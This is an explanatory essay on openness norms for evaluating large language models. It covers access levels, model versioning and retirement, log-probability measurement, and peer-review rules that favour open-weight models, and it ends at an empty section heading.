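# Openness norms for evaluating large language models: the case for broad research access, its costs and its limits

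## What "open" and "closed" mean for a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes, for each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A chatbot writes its answers by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers (trillions in the largest models) that training adjusts until the program predicts its training text well. Anyone who has the weights, some code and enough hardware can run the model. Everyone else has to send text to someone who can run it, either through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program submit thousands of inputs and collect the outputs.

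Evaluating a model means finding out what it does, what it could do, or how it works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses AI models, the systems around them or the organisations that operate them. An evaluation can be a set of exam questions, a week of trying to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, or a search through the model's internal numbers for the cause of an odd answer. How much of this outsiders can do depends on the access the developer gives them. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), most academic evaluation used to deal with models whose parameters, data and methods were public. The makers of several leading commercial models now keep most of those details private. Openness norms are rules for this situation.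 They cover which models researchers should choose to study and what developers owe to people who want to test their models.

### Three questions inside one word

A language model can be open in some respects and closed in others. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, divide access by the aspect of the model that a developer shares (outputs, weights, training data), the style in which people may use it (querying, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying) and the group that receives it (staff, governments, auditors, researchers, the public). For evaluation, "style" is a little too narrow, since a contract can restrict a tester as much as software can. It is more useful to ask what a model's developer has opened, to whom, and on what terms.

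Besides the final weights, a developer could open the training data, the training code, the training logs and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). An inventory by Brundage and colleagues lists more than thirty items, among them versions of the model with few safety measures, records of computing use, board minutes and interviews with staff. The developer may give access to everyone, to a group of vetted researchers or to a single contractor. The terms of access cover the price, the tests permitted and the right to publish. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers typically share non-public information under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. An auditor who has the weights but no right to publish may therefore tell the public less than a student who tests the model through a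 chatbot account and blogs about the results.

The terms "open-weight" and "fully open" are more precise than "open source", which people have applied to very different arrangements. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, this requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the model's whole probability distribution for any input. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. A closed model is available to outsiders only through the developer's chat product or API.

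### The release gradient

The graded view of openness goes back to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), written at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. It sets out six levels, which Solaiman drew from releases between 2018 and 2022:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. DeepMind's language model Gopher is an example.
- Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps and watches for misuse in between. In 2019 OpenAI put out its model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
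- Hosted: people use the system through an interface on the developer's own servers, as with ChatGPT.
- API: other programs can query the model, and customers can sometimes fine-tune it, that is, train it further on examples of their own. OpenAI first released GPT-3 this way, for queries only.
- Downloadable: the weights are out, but the developer holds back other components, such as the training data.
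- Fully open: every component is available. Solaiman's cases include GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI, and BLOOM, which a community of over 1,000 researchers built in public.

Models released nearer the open end are easier for outsiders to audit and for the community to study, but their misuse is harder to control. Solaiman also found that closed and limited releases became more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' more powerful models, while language models under six billion parameters stayed mostly near the open end.

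The gradient is an imperfect measure of how much an evaluator can do. A staged release is a schedule rather than a level of access, and GPT-2, which was released in stages, ended up downloadable. Access can also be gated or public at several levels, since a developer can restrict even a download to approved people, though Solaiman warns that this is not very reliable because researchers in the same circles share files. Kembery and colleagues object that any spectrum suggests that the uses of a model grow in step with access to it, which is not always true. For example, someone who has the training data but not the weights cannot query the model, but can search the data for leaked exam questions, which someone with only the weights cannot do.

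Releasing a model component does not guarantee that people can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a component's availability from people's practical ability to use it, which depends on resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and skill) and utility (for instance, the languages a model handles or the quality of its documentation). One of their examples is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Running it at reduced precision takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. Running it at its original precision with full-length inputs takes twelve.

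The cost has grown since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, and Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about a fifth more memory than its weights occupy. Running this one would therefore take twelve of Nvidia's larger H200 processors, which cost roughly $384,000 at the early 2025 prices they give.

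A university group without that money can rent access to an open-weight model. Outside companies offered Llama 3.1 405B at $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. A rented open-weight model has one big advantage over a closed one, which is that the tester knows which model is answering. Some hosts also return probabilities, and Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service that gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. These services lower the hardware barrier, at least for the models they choose to offer.

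### How far an evaluator can see

The term "release" describes the developer's decision. Evaluators use a second set of terms, borrowed from software testing, to describe how much of the model they can access. Casper and colleagues define these terms in the way that best suits language models.

With black-box access, testers can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes this as the weakest form of access to a trained model and the least that an informative audit requires. It still lets testers put new questions to the system itself, which they can't do by reading the developer's reports.

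Grey-box access adds some internal information, usually the probabilities behind the output. Michaelov and colleagues illustrate why this is useful with a story about Marissa, who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A tester wants to know whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves", which is unusual but possible, than to "water", which is absurd. With access to the probabilities, the tester can compare the two words directly. With text alone, the tester sees only the word the model produces, perhaps "clothes", and learns nothing about the other two. Asking the model which word is better would instead test its ability to answer questions about language.

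For whole sentences evaluators usually work with the log-probability. A model's probability for a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum:

log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

An evaluator can test whether a model has learned a grammar rule by computing this sum for a correct sentence and for the same sentence with one error, then checking which sum is higher.

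White-box access means full access to a model's weights and internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input), with the ability to modify the model. An evaluator with this access can fine-tune the model to see whether a little extra training brings back a dangerous skill that it never displayed in conversation, which is impossible with access to probabilities alone. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, analyses over 250 publications that needed a model's weights and finds seven distinct kinds of use. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This matters for companies that will never publish their weights, and it is one form of structured access, meaning controlled interaction with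 a model that the developer does not hand over.

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. It lets an evaluator check whether the test questions were in the training data, which is hard to determine from the weights alone. This access is independent of the other levels, so an auditor could have all the documents but be unable to query the model. The boundary with white-box access is not quite settled, as Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it outside the box. The second usage is more convenient for open-weight models, whose developers commonly publish the weights but withhold the training data.

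### Four cases

The three questions give quite different answers for four models that an evaluator might pick up today.

| Case | What is open | To whom | On what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in a browser (ChatGPT) | Text output of a complete product | Users in the countries and age groups the provider accepts | Free or by subscription, under the provider's rules; the system can change without notice |
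| Dated snapshot behind an API (a dated GPT-4o) | Output of a named version, some control over sampling, sometimes log-probabilities | Customers with an account | A price per token, under the provider's rules; the provider can retire the version |
| Open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Final weights and the means to run them | Anyone with the hardware, or a host who has it | Download under the company's own licence |
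| Fully open model (Olmo 3) | Weights, training data, code, checkpoints, logs | Anyone; the smaller versions need far less hardware | Download; users pay for their own computing |

A browser chatbot gives black-box access to a system built around a language model, not to the model alone. The system adds hidden instructions from the provider, filters on the output, and perhaps web search and a memory of earlier chats. A tester who gets a strange answer cannot tell which part of the system produced it.

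A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model that should not change after release. Michaelov and colleagues counted three snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024. Giving the date makes clear which version was tested, and if the API returns log-probabilities, the tester has partial, or grey-box, access. But the tester still has to trust the provider that nothing else in the pipeline has changed.

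TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot published Kimi's weights at the start of November 2026. Anyone who can host the model has white-box access to it, and Moonshot cannot revoke that access. However, the weights alone do not provide outside-the-box access, so researchers may be unable to determine what the model learned from which text.

Olmo is a line of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with materials from every stage of development: the roughly six trillion tokens of pretraining text, the larger pool from which they selected it, the code for processing data, training and testing, the logs, and the intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to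 the training data. When training on mathematics problems raises a score, they can also check that the model had not already seen the answers. Repeating the whole process would be expensive, since the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on up to 1,024 H100 processors, or about $2.75 million at rental prices.

Small models are often enough for research on how models learn. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, presents five fully open models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one eight-processor machine. None of these models is a substitute for the strongest commercial systems, and a study of Olmicro does not show how ChatGPT behaves.

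### Two open-first norms

"Open-first" has no settled meaning in the literature on evaluating models. Here it means that openness is the default and anyone who departs from it must justify doing so. Researchers and developers can both depart from it, so there are two norms, one for each group.

The norm is that researchers should study an open-weight model, or a fully open one where the question calls for it, unless the question requires a closed model. In that case they should give the reason in writing and limit their conclusions to what the access supports. The nearest published statement is the advice of Michaelov and colleagues, "if it is possible to use an OPEN-WEIGHT MODEL, do", with a documented review of the risks to validity for those who cannot. Blankvoort (2026) goes further in *The benefits of open-source AI*, a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, and calls for strictly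 open models wherever possible, but still leaves "some limited role" for research on proprietary models through their APIs.

Under this norm, developers should give outside evaluators the access their evaluation needs and let them publish what they find, unless there is a specific and stated reason to withhold it. The norm does not require developers to publish weights. Brundage and colleagues come close to it on depth, since they want auditors to receive non-public information in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide. They are further from it on breadth, because they think many details should stay confidential and would let companies publish redacted reports.

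Either norm can hold without the other. If every linguistics department switched to Olmo and documented each exception, the researchers' norm would be in full force, but it would not oblige a company that offers only a chat page to provide more access. The same company could satisfy the developers' norm for particular evaluations by letting independent teams examine its weights on its premises and publish freely, even if those teams never looked at an open-weight model or explained why not.

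Developers do not automatically satisfy their norm by publishing weights. They still owe an evaluator who needs the training data to check for leaked test questions either the data or a reason for withholding it. The researchers' norm depends on somebody releasing weights, but this doesn't have to be a duty. Ai2 and Moonshot published theirs without being obliged to.

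## The argument that findings about a model must be checkable

The main reason for the researchers' norm is that when someone reports that a model is good at algebra, or biased against older job applicants, other people should be able to repeat the test and find out whether that is true. *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (Ollion, Shen and colleagues, 2024) already discussed the merits and limits of commercial models in social science. Michaelov and colleagues go further and work out which kinds of conclusion a closed model can support.

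Their argument covers research that says something about how a model will behave in future, even if only that the same test would give a similar result next month. It doesn't cover someone who uses a chatbot to polish a manuscript. Laid out as premises, it runs like this:

1. A finding about a model has to hold for later runs of whatever goes by the same name.
2. It has to be a finding about the model, as opposed to the software around it.
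3. It has to rest on a measurement that suits the question.
4. Closed models put all three in doubt, and having the weights removes most of the doubt.

Researchers should therefore use an open-weight model when they can. The first three premises would also apply to a thermometer, and few people would dispute them, but the fourth needs defending. Michaelov and colleagues divide it into problems of versioning, credit assignment and information restriction. In their strict sense, a "closed model" is a system that takes in text, processes it in a hidden way and returns text. An API that offers dated snapshots or log-probabilities is less closed, but they argue that these features rarely solve any of the three problems in practice.

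### When the model changes under its name

Suppose a tester gives a chatbot the same test in March and June, and the score drops. In between, the company may have fine-tuned the model, replaced it with a newer snapshot under the same name, rewritten the chatbot's hidden instructions or switched on a memory of the tester's earlier chats. Companies don't always announce such changes or make them for every user at once. Even with the same weights, a change of hardware or numerical precision can alter the output, and providers rarely disclose these details. The tester therefore can't tell whether the March result was a fluke or the product changed.

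The best-known example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a comparison of the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks. One task was to decide, thinking step by step, whether a number such as 17077 is prime. In the paper's first draft, which used 500 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and Scientific American covered the result in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had deteriorated, and they took the drop as confirmation. Some of them thought OpenAI had weakened it to save money, which the company denied.

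Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero. They gave the same four snapshots 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that the last digit could not show that a number was composite. The March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four were about equally bad at the task and were guessing.

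Their explanation depends on the difference between a capability and a behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which is expensive and which companies don't repeat for the same model. Its behaviour also depends on fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent. They confirmed that the June GPT-4 had stopped reasoning step by step when told to. But they thought the March version had mostly only appeared to reason, since it listed the possible divisors and then gave an answer without trying them.

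Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The June version of GPT-4 labelled almost 99% of the numbers composite, which gives a score of about 50% on a test split evenly between primes and composites, regardless of whether the model can tell them apart.

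The 84% is probably not evidence that the March version had a real ability. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and about two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. It would have scored roughly the same on the composites by answering "prime" for every number that didn't end in an even digit or a 5.

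So Narayanan and Kapoor were right about ability, and nobody disputed that the behaviour had changed drastically in three months. That change is enough to create the versioning problem, because a result obtained with "GPT-4" in March did not hold for "GPT-4" in June. Both versions were dated snapshots, so the case shows that a product name is too vague to identify a model, but it is not evidence that a dated snapshot changes over time. Narayanan and Kapoor could test their suspicion because Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and responses and because OpenAI still served both snapshots. According to Michaelov and colleagues, neither version of GPT-3.5 is available any more, so nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 half of the experiment.

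### When the model disappears

Retiring a model is the more drastic form of the versioning problem. An early case was Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Blankvoort notes that nearly a hundred papers had used Codex by March 2023, when OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the model.

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, and found that 20,575 used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, providers had shut down at least one of the closed models used in 34.3% of these papers, and had either shut down or announced the retirement of at least one in 71.6%. For 1,348 papers, every one of these closed models had been shut down. Only 14% of the model mentions named an exact snapshot, so the counts assume that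 a paper's "GPT-4" became unavailable when the GPT-4 line was shut down.

Medicine has the same problem, partly because journals are slow to publish. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 172 papers that cited Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their abstracts, a third of which came out after Anthropic had retired it. Across the 50 most-used models, 42% of mentions were of a model retired before the paper was published or within two years afterward. Wolfrath and colleagues extracted the model names with the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027.

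The companies' retirement schedules leave little time to check findings about a model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models as a rule, but announced the GPT-4o shutdown only three months ahead. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice. The company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, a snapshot from September 2025, on 30 November 2026. It lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retiring models and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

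Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Preserved weights don't help with replication until people outside the company can query them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and through the API on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It made no such promise for other models, because the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

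Dong and colleagues measure whether anyone can run the original experiment again, which is a narrower question than whether its conclusion is true. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in its own study disappeared within about three months, while the raw outputs survived. Other people can still rescore those outputs, but they can't ask the models new questions. A model's retirement does most harm to claims about that particular model, because researchers can test a claim about language models in general on a different one.

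Model retirement is only one of several obstacles to reproduction. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) found only five of 69 software engineering studies fit for reproduction, and could not fully reproduce any of the five. Retired models were a problem in at least four studies, but missing documentation and code that would not run were problems too. Open weights would have solved only the problem of retired models.

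### When something else produced the answer

Even if a closed chatbot never changed, testers would still face a credit assignment problem, because they can't tell which part of the system produced an answer. When a chatbot multiplies two long numbers correctly, the system may have passed them to a calculator. The provider's hidden instructions make comparisons especially hard, because language models are very sensitive to small changes in a prompt. A tester who compares two chatbots is comparing them under different prompts, at least part of which the tester has never seen.

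There is a less visible source of confusion in decoding, the rule by which the system picks a token from the model's probabilities. Take a question whose correct answer is "yes", and a model that gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 45%. If the system always picks the likeliest token, it answers correctly every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it is wrong 45% of the time. Many systems use a setting in between, called temperature, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

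P′(yes) = 0.55^(1/T) / (0.55^(1/T) + 0.45^(1/T))

At T = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues chose, the model outputs "yes" 88% of the time. The same weights therefore give an accuracy of 55%, 88% or 100%, depending on a setting in the system around the model.

API customers used to have some control over the decoding rule. Anthropic removed the temperature setting and two related settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and advises customers to steer the model through the prompt instead. An evaluator who runs open weights can choose the decoding rule and report it.

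Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way around the problem for closed models as companies now offer them. A provider could host the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or let customers configure everything around it. Failing that, researchers could test the whole product and report that they did. If the version were fixed, they could soundly conclude that product A scored higher than product B, but not that A contains the better language model.

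Evaluators can still study how the whole product behaves, filters included, which is what a school choosing a tutoring chatbot or a regulator looking into harm to children wants to know. The credit assignment problem matters to them only when they ask what caused a behavior, but the versioning problem still affects them in full.

### When the tester can only ask

The information restriction problem concerns the measurement itself. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model would want to know how close the second most likely diagnosis came. Most methods of estimating this use the probabilities behind the output. If a closed model hides those probabilities, the doctor can still ask it for a percentage, but that percentage is also generated text and may not match them.

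Linguists have studied this gap more closely than anyone, because they often test grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a single error. The example below, which uses invented log-probabilities, tests whether a model has learned that the verb must agree with "letters" and not with the nearer noun "lawyer".

| Part of the sentence | "… were lost" | "… was lost" |
|---|---|---|
| The letters from the lawyer | −24.0 | −24.0 |
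| were / was | −2.1 | −3.7 |
| lost | −4.4 | −4.6 |
| Sum | −30.5 | −32.3 |

The correct sentence's log probability is higher by 1.8. Since these are natural logarithms, the model applies the rule correctly on this pair, giving the correct sentence e^1.8, or about six times, the probability of the wrong one.

The reason for comparing two sentences, when a single score might seem enough, is that a sentence's probability depends heavily on what it is about. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the example of GPT-2, which assigned a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the faulty "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth mostly write about one moon. They treat a sentence as a message m that a writer expresses either correctly or with an error. If ε is the small chance of an error and K the number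 of errors the writer could make at that point, then approximately:

P(correct sentence) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(sentence with one error) ≈ P(m) × ε(1 − ε)/K

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. The probability of the message cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the error. Some linguists object that a model that had really learned grammar would not need the comparison, and that a single probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that we should not expect such a threshold, because rare messages lower the probability of grammatical sentences and common messages raise the probability of ungrammatical ones. The theory's predictions held when they tested them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

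Now take the log-probabilities away. The tester types "The letters from the lawyer" and the chatbot continues with "arrived", which has the same form in the singular and the plural and so reveals nothing about agreement. The remaining option is to ask which sentence is better English, 1 or 2, and to ask again with the order swapped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model's log-probabilities are as follows:

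- Correct sentence listed first: −1.2 for the answer "1" and −0.4 for "2".
- Correct sentence listed second: −1.4 for "1" and −0.3 for "2".

The likelier answer is "2" both times, so the tester records one right answer and one wrong one, which is what a coin would be expected to give. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, have a formula that averages out this kind of bias towards one position:

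½ × [(−1.2 + 0.4) + (−0.3 + 1.4)] = 0.15

A value of 0.15 is a weak preference for the correct sentence, compared with 1.8 when the tester measures the sentences directly. The tester would need log-probabilities to compute either figure.

Real models show the same kind of mismatch. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than asking it. They conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar does not show that it lacks the rule. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped letting users get log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its models, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

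Song and colleagues tested 21 open models both by measuring probabilities and by asking the models directly. Agreement between the two methods was weak, about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers measured probabilities, while larger ones did better when asked. Michaelov and colleagues reasonably infer that a question-and-answer test may favor big commercial models in a comparison with smaller open ones. The usual complaint that asking underestimates a model may also not apply to the strongest systems. With those systems, testers can no longer tell knowledge of grammar from skill at answering questions about grammar.

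### Which conclusions each kind of model can support

Michaelov and colleagues sum up their argument in a table of research goals. In other words than theirs, it comes to this:

| Research goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system did a thing at least once | Enough | Enough |
| Produce a candidate answer that people can check independently | Enough | Enough |
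| Evaluate how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the version is fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if the version is fixed and the other components are known | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from the outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from the model's internal workings | Impossible | Sometimes; may also take training data or code |

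The table overrates open weights in one entry, which lists them as enough for explaining behaviour from outputs. But the checklist at the end of the same paper requires researchers to know the model's design, including its training data where relevant, before they explain why it behaved as it did. The checklist is the safer guide, because researchers need to know what was in the training data to tell whether a model reasons its way to an answer or remembers it.

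The checklist has three questions for authors. The first is whether any main claim depends on a model's behaviour carrying over to other occasions. If none does, the other two questions don't apply. The second is whether the system is clearly identified, stable and available for others to test. For a model behind a chat page or an API, the answer is generally no, and the paper then needs to give a strong justification. The third is whether there is enough information about the model for the particular claim. A benchmark score may need only the model's text output, while a claim about robustness or bias usually needs the output probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues want conference organisers to consider making the checklist compulsory, and they regard unjustified conclusions from closed models as valid grounds for rejecting a paper.

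### Objections

Hundreds of millions of people use language models, mostly through commercial products, and research that ignored those products would miss most of what matters to the public. Michaelov and colleagues partly agree. They argue that research on how AI affects people, or on the harm a chatbot does, should generally test the systems people use and explain that choice. But they don't think researchers should choose a closed model because its reported scores make it look like the best, since closed models can't support the kind of comparison that claim depends on.

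This reply works for some research but not all. If a closed system solves a problem that every available open-weight model fails, its success is an existence proof, which their own table allows. It shows what AI can now do, even if nobody can say how much of the credit belongs to the model. Dong and colleagues make the related point that a paper about a newly released system has to study that system and can't substitute another. In their collection, the median open-weight model had eight billion parameters. A finding about a model of that size may be repeatable and still be a poor guide to one with trillions. The objection therefore still holds for research on the strongest systems, though it has much less force against a study of how language models pick up verb agreement.

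Michaelov and colleagues make an exception for existence proofs, which don't need a stable version of the model. When a chatbot produces a mathematical proof, mathematicians can check it without the chatbot. Evidence of bad behaviour can't be checked this way. If a tester reports that a chatbot told someone to stop taking their medication, and the company has since retired that version, readers have to trust the transcript. A single case can also show that the behaviour happened, but not how often. The exception is sound, but it doesn't cover claims about rates, such as "it happens in 7% of conversations", which many evaluators want to make.

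Another objection is that open weights don't reveal the training data, so a high score may reflect contamination rather than skill. Michaelov and colleagues concede this and recommend fully open models where possible. They also concede that open weights make a stable version possible but don't guarantee it. A developer can replace or remove the files, and results vary with hardware and software. They advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model, publish their code and, if they have the resources, keep a copy of the model. These problems don't favour closed models, whose developers usually withhold the training data as well as the weights. But reviewers should still ask about contamination and reproducibility when a study uses an open-weight model.

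The objection from cost is harder to answer. Closed models are easy to use and often cheap or free, whereas a large open-weight model needs hardware that most universities don't have. Michaelov and colleagues reply that if the cheaper study's conclusions are unreliable, it is unclear what anyone learns from it. They also point to rented open-weight models, free software and public services such as the European Deep Inference Fabric. The first reply is too strong, since people can still learn something about a closed product at a given time from a dated and well-documented test. The second is better, because renting an open-weight model solves most of the versioning problem without requiring researchers to own the hardware.

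But the burden still falls unevenly. Dong and colleagues found that when the share of a country's papers using open-weight models was ten percentage points higher, its GDP per person was 20 to 33% higher, depending on the year. The use of closed models had the weakest link with wealth. The use of models above 70 billion parameters was also the most concentrated in a few institutions. Dong and colleagues don't claim that these correlations are causal, but they note that the pattern is consistent with paid APIs needing no local hardware. A journal that rejected every paper based on a closed model would turn away more work from places that can afford an API account but not the hardware to run open models, unless someone paid for their access to open models.

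## Rules for choosing which model to study

Researchers have proposed rules for favouring open models that range from limiting what peer reviewers may ask for to giving up commercial models. Nearly all are advice. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of only one research venue with a policy on studying closed models, and it restricts reviewers rather than authors.

### From the weakest rule to the strongest

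Soon after GPT-4 came out, Rogers (2023) proposed in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* that reviewers in natural language processing should not be able to require a comparison with any model that isn't open and "reasonably reproducible". The field had long had one famous model that every paper was expected to beat, and students worried that reviewers would now ask why GPT-4 was missing from their papers.

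If a student changes how a model learns to translate and then compares it with GPT-4, the student can't tell from the scores whether the change helped. GPT-4 may be larger, may have seen the test sentences in training, or may already use the same method. Rogers accepts GPT-4's score as evidence of what is possible, but not as a point of comparison.

Her definition of "open" is strict. People must be able to download the model, run it offline and pass it on after the provider withdraws it, and its makers must document the training data for each version. By this definition, an open-weight model with secret training data is closed, and reviewers couldn't demand it either.

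ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review service for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), has a milder version of this rule. Its guidelines let reviewers ask for a comparison with a closed model only if it bears directly on the paper's claims. A paper that claims to present the world's best translation system must compare it with commercial systems, but a paper about the effect of one change in training need not. This exception improves on the original wording, which would let authors claim to beat every system while refusing to compare theirs with closed ones.

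Authors can report a reviewer who breaks the guideline. The area chair, who oversees the reviews, judges the complaint and takes it into account in the summary recommendation. ACL Rolling Review can also bar "highly irresponsible" reviewers from submitting their own papers in the next cycle, but its examples are extremely terse, unprofessional or machine-written reviews and do not include demands for GPT-4. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) only encourages authors to use open models.

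Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, say that researchers who can choose their model should include an open-weight one as a baseline, make that part of the study reproducible from the published materials, and report how far the models agree. The 22 authors classify the open baseline as something researchers "should" do, not something they "must" do. They don't expect one when the model is incidental to the study, or when it would mean asking participants to do everything twice. They say reviewers should look for an open model or a convincing argument that using one was impractical, and shouldn't mark a study down for the open model's lower scores.

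The title of a comment by Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) states the next rule: *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. Spirling had already objected to companies' secrecy about training data and their freedom to change it at any time, according to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*. This rule puts the burden of justification on anyone who uses a closed model, so it is stricter in principle than a request for an open baseline. In practice it can be easier to satisfy, because writing a paragraph of justification takes less work than running the experiment again on an open model.

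The rule's effect depends on reviewers rejecting poor reasons for choosing a model, such as its popularity. Authors may not volunteer the weaknesses of their choice. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 72 papers on security and software engineering, each of which had at least one flaw specific to language models. The papers discussed only 15.7% of those flaws. ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to check that authors have explained their choice of models, but it asks this for open and closed models alike.

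In psychology, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, recommend giving priority to open models and standardising how researchers report their use. Crockett, one of the co-authors, goes further in a solo essay, *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), urging colleagues to "insist on using open-source models with transparent documentation" instead of proprietary ones, partly for reproducibility and partly because company executives, whose goals differ from those of scientists, control the proprietary models. The essay is mainly about AI as a tool for gathering, analysing and simulating human data, and it doesn't discuss whether a social scientist may study ChatGPT itself.

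| Rule | Who should follow it | What happens to a paper that uses only a closed model | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't demand closed baselines (Rogers; ACL Rolling Review) | Reviewers | Nothing | Authors can report breaches to the area chair |
| Add an open-weight baseline (Baltes and colleagues) | Software engineering researchers who control the choice of model | It needs an open model too, or a reason for leaving it out | Advice only |
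| Justify proprietary models (Palmer and colleagues) | Academic researchers | It needs an explicit reason | Advice only, though ACL reviewers check that authors explain their choice of models |
| Put open models first and standardise reporting (McLoughlin and colleagues) | Psychologists | It has used the second-best option | Advice only |
| Insist on open models (Crockett) | Social scientists using AI as a tool | It should have used an open model | Advice only |

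Several disciplines reached the same view, but some of the same people were involved. Alexis Palmer co-wrote both the 2024 comment and the psychology paper. Noah Smith, who also co-wrote the 2024 comment, had helped with the blog post on baselines, as had Leon Derczynski, who later co-chaired the ACL's ethics committee. This overlap doesn't make the arguments worse, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence than five independent verdicts would be.

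### How far open models trail

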